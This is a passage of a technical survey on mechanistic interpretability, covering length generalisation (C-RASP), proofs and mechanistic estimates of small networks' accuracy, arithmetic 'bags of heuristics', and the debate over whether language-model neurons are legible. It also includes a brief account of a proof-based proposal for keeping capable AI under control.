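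Zhou, Bradley and colleagues call their conjecture "phenomenological" because it concerns what transformers can learn and does not claim that their weights resemble the program. The conjecture also doesn't predict how far beyond the training lengths a network will work. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not make a task easy to learn, because a large transformer starts out as a chaotic mixture of many computations and training may not find the program. Performance on longer inputs also depends on the architecture. In *Repeat After Me* (2024), transformers that encoded positions in different ways learned to copy strings of up to 50 tokens, and one of them then copied strings of up to 1,000 tokens almost perfectly.

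### A guarantee, under ideal conditions

Failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, addressed this with C-RASP, a more precisely defined language. Its programs count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine true-or-false results. A program of this kind can recognise round brackets nested to any depth:

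```
opened(i) = number of "(" up to position i
closed(i) = number of ")" up to position i
fault(i)  = closed(i) > opened(i)
faults(i) = number of positions up to i with a fault
balanced  = opened = closed and faults = 0, at the end
```

On `())(`, both counts end at two, but there is a fault at the third position, so the program rejects the string.

An extended version of C-RASP can also refer to nearby positions and to regular patterns of positions. Huang, Yang and colleagues prove that if a program in this version solves a task, an idealised form of training will eventually produce transformers that handle inputs twice as long as those they learned from. The training procedure picks a transformer that is right on every input up to the training length and minimises a measure of complexity. This limits the choice to finitely many algorithms. Any algorithm that fails at some length is ruled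 out once the training inputs are that long, so eventually only algorithms that are right at every length remain.

They also show that some tasks have no such program. When a transformer covered by the theorem processes the second half of an input, the information it uses from the first half must fit into a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Copying an arbitrary 1,000-bit string requires all 1,000 bits, so long enough strings will exceed any such limit.

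In experiments, whether a task had a C-RASP program correctly predicted whether transformers would generalise to longer strings. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four had none. The transformers generalised on all 13 languages with programs but failed on the rest.

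The theorem assumes perfect training and does not specify how long the training inputs must be. It covers only transformers with learned position vectors or no position information, which excludes most current language models. In the experiments, the researchers tried increasingly complex settings until one worked well on strings of up to 100 symbols, so the results concern what a well-chosen network can learn.

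A network may still fail on a task that has a short program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained ten networks to count, and only one generalised. Someone who knew only that counting has a short program would have expected all ten to generalise, and could not have predicted which inputs the other nine would get wrong.

### Language models that have already seen a great deal

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) tested the theory on pretrained language models. The models had to copy a string forwards or backwards, or find the symbol to the left or right of a given one. C-RASP predicts that direction should make no difference and that repeated symbols should make copying hard. It also predicts that when the given symbol occurs several times, a model should be able to learn to find its first occurrence but not its last.

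Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, given only a prompt with a few examples, behaved differently on strings of up to 50 symbols. All did better going right than left. They copied repeated symbols almost perfectly but did poorly at finding a symbol that occurred more than once, even when they needed only the first occurrence. The theory is about what a network learns from training on a task, so these results do not refute it. It is also unclear which lengths, if any, were new to models trained on so much text.

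The predicted weakness did appear in longer copying tasks. Veitsman and colleagues had the models copy paragraphs of random pseudo-Latin about 500 tokens long. Errors almost always began after tokens that had several different successors in the paragraph, where an induction head has no way to select the right one. This result comes closest to predicting individual errors because it narrows down where they may occur, but the researchers found no further pattern in when the models made errors or what they wrote instead.

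They also trained a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each of ten tasks, with inputs of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. It stayed perfect on the six tasks that have C-RASP programs and got worse on the four that do not. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. The results include only training runs that fitted their training data perfectly and come from a single model that is small by current standards.

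### Where agreement held

The table compares experiments by what was new in each. On inputs new to the description, the successful descriptions mostly predicted whether the network would generalise on a task or answer correctly. Descriptions that had to predict the network's exact output did worse, except for the parity automaton.

| Description | New to the network | New to the description | Did agreement hold? |
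|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton for parity (van Rossem and Saxe) | Strings of 11 to 10,000 symbols | The same strings | Yes |
| Automaton for email addresses (Weiss and colleagues) | Odd strings such as `25.net` | Strings found by a search | No, even after many corrections |
| Dark-matter formula (Cranmer and colleagues) | Dense halos | Dense halos | No, the formula was more accurate |
| Programs for attention heads (Hayes and colleagues) | Probably nothing | Benchmark questions | Scores held, but deletion often did as well |
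| Decompiled programs (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues) | Strings of 51 to 150 symbols | Nothing | Yes, where decompilation succeeded |
| Simplified attention, brackets (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues) | Nesting beyond ten | Nesting beyond ten | No, with errors in both directions |
| Simplified copying head, code (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues) | Other programming languages | The same languages | No, 75% fell to as low as 61% |
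| Circuit for names (Nainani and colleagues) | Probably nothing | Prompts repeating both names | Not for outputs, but the same parts were involved |
| Causal variables (Huang, Tao and colleagues) | Possibly some formats and languages | Altered prompts | Mostly, for whether answers were right |
| C-RASP programs (Huang, Yang and colleagues) | Strings of 51 to 150 symbols | Not fitted to a network | Yes, for which tasks generalise |
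| C-RASP programs, pretrained model (Veitsman and colleagues) | Task inputs of 101 to 200 tokens | Not fitted to a network | Yes, for which tasks generalise |

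## How long a complete description has to be

Descriptions often fail on new inputs because they leave out something the network does. A complete description gives the network's output on every input, including the inputs it gets wrong. The weights are a complete description, but people want a much shorter one.

The length of a complete description varies widely among small networks. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues pruned a program of 16 million lines to three, though the shorter program matched the network less closely. One of Friedman and colleagues' exact programs needed about 300 lines plus its final weights to sort short lists. Nobody has a readable complete description of a language model, and researchers disagree about whether a short one could exist.

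### Learning with networks, running code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people can be sure of controlling very capable AI only if they run software with a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. They consider language models "far too messy" for such proofs to be easy, so they want to use networks for learning and ordinary code for everything afterwards:

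1. Train a network, which discovers knowledge and algorithms that no programmer could write down.
2. Have an AI system turn what the network learned into ordinary code, for example by studying its weights.
3. Write a formal specification of what the code must and must not do. People stay in charge of this step.
4. Have an AI system find a proof that the code meets the specification, and build hardware that refuses to run code without a valid proof.

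They expect the code to perform as well as the network. Networks learn well because their outputs change smoothly with their weights, so training can improve them little by little. After training, this advantage no longer matters, and other software can do the same job just as efficiently. Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. One proof checker they mention has only 300 lines of Python. Michaud and colleagues carried out the plan on a small scale by turning a recurrent network into an addition program and proving the program correct.

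The code in this plan can be too long for a person to read, since a machine checks the proof. It also doesn't have to match the network, because it replaces the black box instead of explaining it, as Rudin recommends. If the conversion loses something, the code may be less capable, but the proof still holds. However, the network's abilities must fit into code with enough structure for a proof, and a program that only repeated the network's arithmetic would be as messy as the network. Writing the specification may be just as hard. Defining what it means to keep people without a password out of a computer is fairly easy, but defining a catastrophe is much harder.

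### Using a description to prove accuracy

A description can also guide proofs about the network itself. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved statements of the form "this network is right on at least $b$ per cent of inputs". They judged each proof by its tightness, meaning how close $b$ comes to the true accuracy, and by its length, measured as the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate $b$. A bound of 0 per cent takes no computation, while running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes a great deal. A good description should give a bound close to the exact accuracy with far less computation.

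Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each from different random starting weights, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has a single attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. There are 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of them on average.

The networks all work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. On the input 40, 40, 40, 41, the single 41 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53 per cent, of the attention, which should be just enough for the network to output 41.

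Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of turning this account into a proof. The table shows four of them, with averages over all the networks.

| Method | Proven accuracy | Operations | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Try only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Assume the worst about each part separately | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
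| Also simplify the attention scores | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |

The second method relies on attention computing an average. If the network gives the right answer on simpler inputs such as 10, 10, 41, 20 and 30, 30, 41, 20, it must also give the right answer on 10, 30, 41, 20, which acts as a mixture of the two. The method therefore only needs to check inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other number.

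The third method avoids going through even these combinations. For example, part of the signal from the last number bypasses the attention head. The proof finds the most harmful effect this signal could have and assumes it always occurs. This is safe but pessimistic, because the worst cases for different parts of the network may never occur together. Knowing which parts hardly vary makes the guarantee much stronger. A version of the proof without this knowledge took about the same number of operations but guaranteed only 34.9 per cent.

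The last column counts the numbers that someone who accepted the description would still have to look up to know exactly what the network does. With no description, these are the 64 scores that the network gives for each of the 16.8 million inputs. With the most detailed description in the table, about 4,000 numbers remain, half as many as the network has weights. The one-line description "Attend to the largest number and copy it" is far from complete. For instance, the copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, although this matters for only about 0.01 per cent of inputs, because the rest contain a larger number.

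These proofs also test how faithful a description is, much more strictly than causal scrubbing does. A proof has to allow for the worst values that the parts left out of the description could take, while causal scrubbing uses only values from random inputs. Among the 151 networks, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds for those whose attention scores depended most purely on the size of the numbers.

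### Small errors that add up

The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. In the product, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so discarding everything else changes the scores little. To save work, Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. They then had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, which made their upper limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof no longer guaranteed anything.

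Errors can compound when numbers are multiplied. If four numbers are each up to 10 per cent too high, their product can be up to 46 per cent too high. With 40 numbers, the product can be 45 times too large. Errors in both directions usually cancel partly, but a proof can rely on this only if it shows why they must. Yip and colleagues had the same problem with modular addition, where the error bound they proved was more than ten times the measured error.

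Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, readable reason explains why the errors in a network do not build up. If they are right, a description can be short and very nearly correct while any proof of its correctness has to be long. They studied networks with one layer, whereas large language models have dozens. One alternative they suggest is to give up worst-case guarantees and look for estimates that hold in typical cases.

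### Estimating accuracy from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that work, has taken this route. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) presents a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks, and asks how well they can be explained. ARC treats an explanation as a mechanistic estimate, an estimate of a network's accuracy or loss derived from its weights and structure rather than from running it on examples. Unlike a proven bound, the estimate can be too high or too low.

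A network with ten weights shows what this involves. It reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which here is simply the smaller one. Its decision depends on the sign of

$$a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1,$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and take different values in different regions of the input space. If the result is positive, the network picks $x_1$ as the smaller number. This is always right when one number is positive and the other negative. When both have the same sign, it is right unless they are so close together that the difference between $a_0$ and $a_1$ matters.

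If we plot the inputs on a plane, the mistakes therefore lie in thin wedges next to the diagonal $x_0 = x_1$. The inputs come from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle. Together the wedges span about 0.03 degrees out of 360, or one part in 13,000. This estimate takes a handful of operations, while measuring the error rate that precisely would take tens of thousands of test inputs.

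Hilton judges mechanistic estimates in two ways. One checks whether they are at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The other is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how surprising the network's performance remains. An event with a chance of one in $2^n$ carries $n$ bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row carry ten bits.

Suppose a small network correctly classifies all 16 possible strings of four round brackets as balanced or not. To someone who expected it to guess at random, these results carry 16 bits of surprise. An explanation should reduce this surprise, but the surprise of any facts it relies on also counts toward the total. If each fact about the weights, such as a certain weight being positive, had an even chance of being true, each one the explanation uses adds one bit.

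| Explanation | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Run all 16 strings and list the results | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Four facts about the weights that settle 12 strings | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Six facts about the weights that settle all 16 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Listing the results is a complete description, but it is no shorter than the results themselves. Hilton counts a network as fully understood when the explanation's total is as low as the amount of selection used in training. If one random network in 64 would get all 16 strings right, finding such a network takes six bits of selection, and the last explanation accounts for all six. For the real network with ten weights, the total was about 40 bits, which Hilton thinks plausibly matches the amount of selection in its training.

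### Where full understanding stops

ARC's researchers more or less fully understand a 32-weight network that finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. They divided its inputs into regions where it behaves simply and used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region. Their estimate of this accuracy was about as efficient as sampling.

The next network they studied closely has 432 weights. It finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so going through them is no longer practical. An explanation that listed them all would contain far more bits of surprise than the weights contain bits. The researchers looked for meaningful parts instead, and found some. Two of the 16 units, numbers 2 and 4, approximately follow these rules:

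$$h_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 + h_4), \qquad h_4' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - h_2 - h_4),$$

where $x$ is the current input and a prime marks the new value. The next table shows what happens on the inputs 3, 1, 5.

| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Unit 2 stores the largest earlier number, and unit 4 stores the amount by which the current number exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far (or zero, if every number is negative). Another unit works with the largest number excluding one particular input. The researchers developed this idea into a hand-built network with 22 units that is right 99 per cent of the time.

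They therefore understand the parts well enough to build a more accurate network, but still cannot explain why the trained one is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Running the trained network on 1,000 random inputs estimates its accuracy with a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the accuracy equally well from the weights, using the same amount of computation. Readers who took up the challenge have described more of the network's parts, but in an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still called the target surprisingly difficult to achieve.

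This is a demanding standard, and someone could reasonably claim to understand the trick with units 2 and 4 without being able to calculate any accuracy from it. But the trained network makes mistakes that the trick doesn't explain, and a complete description has to account for them. Sampling is a poor substitute when the mistakes are very rare, as with the exception that occurs once in a million inputs. ARC hopes that estimates from the weights will eventually be most useful for mistakes like these.

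### From terabytes to a paragraph

If 432 weights are this hard to describe completely, doing the same for a language model may seem hopeless. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more generally that it is in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be more than a billion times shorter than the weights. If that were possible, they argue, people could probably have built a much smaller model to begin with. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

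They also argue that much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases for which no simple rule works. A summary loses these cases first, and they are often where the risks are.

The comparison of sizes is the weaker part of the argument. The number of weights is only an upper limit on how much there is to explain. For example, Van Rossem and Saxe's parity network had 100 units but could be reduced to a two-state automaton. A complete description can also be longer than a paragraph. Programmers maintain systems with millions of lines of code by reading the parts they need.

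The point about unusual cases is stronger, and we can make it exact for memorised facts. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to a million yes-or-no questions, and the answers follow no pattern. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible lists of answers and far fewer short descriptions, so fewer than one list in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list itself. Any complete description of the network will therefore almost certainly need about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, however well we understand how the network works.

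A long description can still be easy to understand. For example, it could consist of a short program that looks up answers in a long table, and a reader would only have to understand the program. The description is much harder to understand if the network combines thousands of overlapping rules instead of keeping the exceptions in a table.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic is a good test of which of these is closer to the truth, because a short exact program for it exists. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as `226 - 68 =`. It used only numbers that each model treats as a single token, which for Llama3-8B means whole numbers up to 1,000.

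They first used interchange interventions to find the parts of the model that affect the answer. A few attention heads bring information about the two numbers and the operation to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. When they replaced everything else with average values, the right answer kept 96 per cent of its relative score. In each of those MLPs, 200 neurons, or about 1.5 per cent, were enough to keep that score high.

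This makes 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each of the four operations. Many respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it. One is most active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the neurons to rules of this kind. The table shows how such rules could combine on 226 − 68. The first rule comes from Llama3-8B, and the others are invented for illustration.

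| Rule | 158 | 159 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **2** | **2** | **1** |

No single rule determines the answer, but the rules together give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", something between a general algorithm and memorised answers.

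Experiments that switched neurons off give good evidence that the rules affect the answers. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and did less damage on other prompts. Switching off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a prompt did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons belonging to other rules.

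The list of rules is long but still incomplete, because it doesn't show which sums the model will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues expected fewer rules to apply to those sums, but on average more did. The neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer on those sums than on the ones the model got right. To predict the mistakes, we would need to know how strongly each neuron responds to each pair of numbers and how much it adds to each answer. A description that included all this would be nearly as detailed as the neurons' weights.

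Analyzing single neurons may still miss a shorter description. In the modular addition networks that Yip and colleagues studied, each neuron seems to prefer an arbitrary set of number pairs, and the integral appears only in the sum over all the neurons. Someone who sorted those neurons by their patterns might also have called them a bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues know of evidence that language models use waves for addition, and consider the waves part of a larger mechanism. They chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons, and they warn that models that split numbers into single digits may work differently. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may also do arithmetic in other ways.

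### Legible neurons

Many researchers had believed that most neurons are unreadable because networks run out of room and pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. This idea, known as superposition, is the main reason for using sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay about single neurons, started a much wider argument. Its author, Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire and had helped establish the older view, argues that he and others misread the early evidence for it.

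In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. He thinks that an apparent mixture of unrelated things usually results from gradual growth. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

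If this is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons and avoid the risk that a sparse autoencoder computes something different from the original network. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against treating the percentages as precise. They depend on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it, and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages.

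*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes more detailed results that Goodfire has since published. The company removed the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token, and the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. In a model with a loss of 2, this would raise perplexity by about 6 per cent. Automatically written explanations could also predict when neurons would be active. So relatively few neurons matter much for any one token, and people can often describe what those neurons respond to.

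Other researchers were less impressed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that does not make any of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton, who wrote *AlgZoo*, said that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

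Cammarata's 90 per cent is compatible with Hilton's 0.01 per cent, which is better read as a rough judgement than as a measurement. Cammarata counts the neurons that have a recognisable role, while Hilton estimates how much of the model's computation anyone can explain. We can know that a neuron responds to the *Titanic* without knowing how strongly it will respond to a given sentence, or how its output will combine with those of thousands of others to produce the next word. In the 432-weight network, we can interpret the units but can't adequately explain the network's accuracy. The arithmetic neurons mostly follow recognisable rules, but those rules don't predict the model's mistakes. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

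Even if every neuron in Qwen3-32B had a perfect one-line description, the list would be more than a million lines long and would not describe how the neurons interact. It could still be very useful, because a person or an AI agent investigating one surprising answer would only have to read the lines for the neurons that were active when the model produced it. Researchers could test whether the list is complete by running the model with activity calculated from the descriptions alone, much as Hayes and colleagues tested their programs for attention heads.
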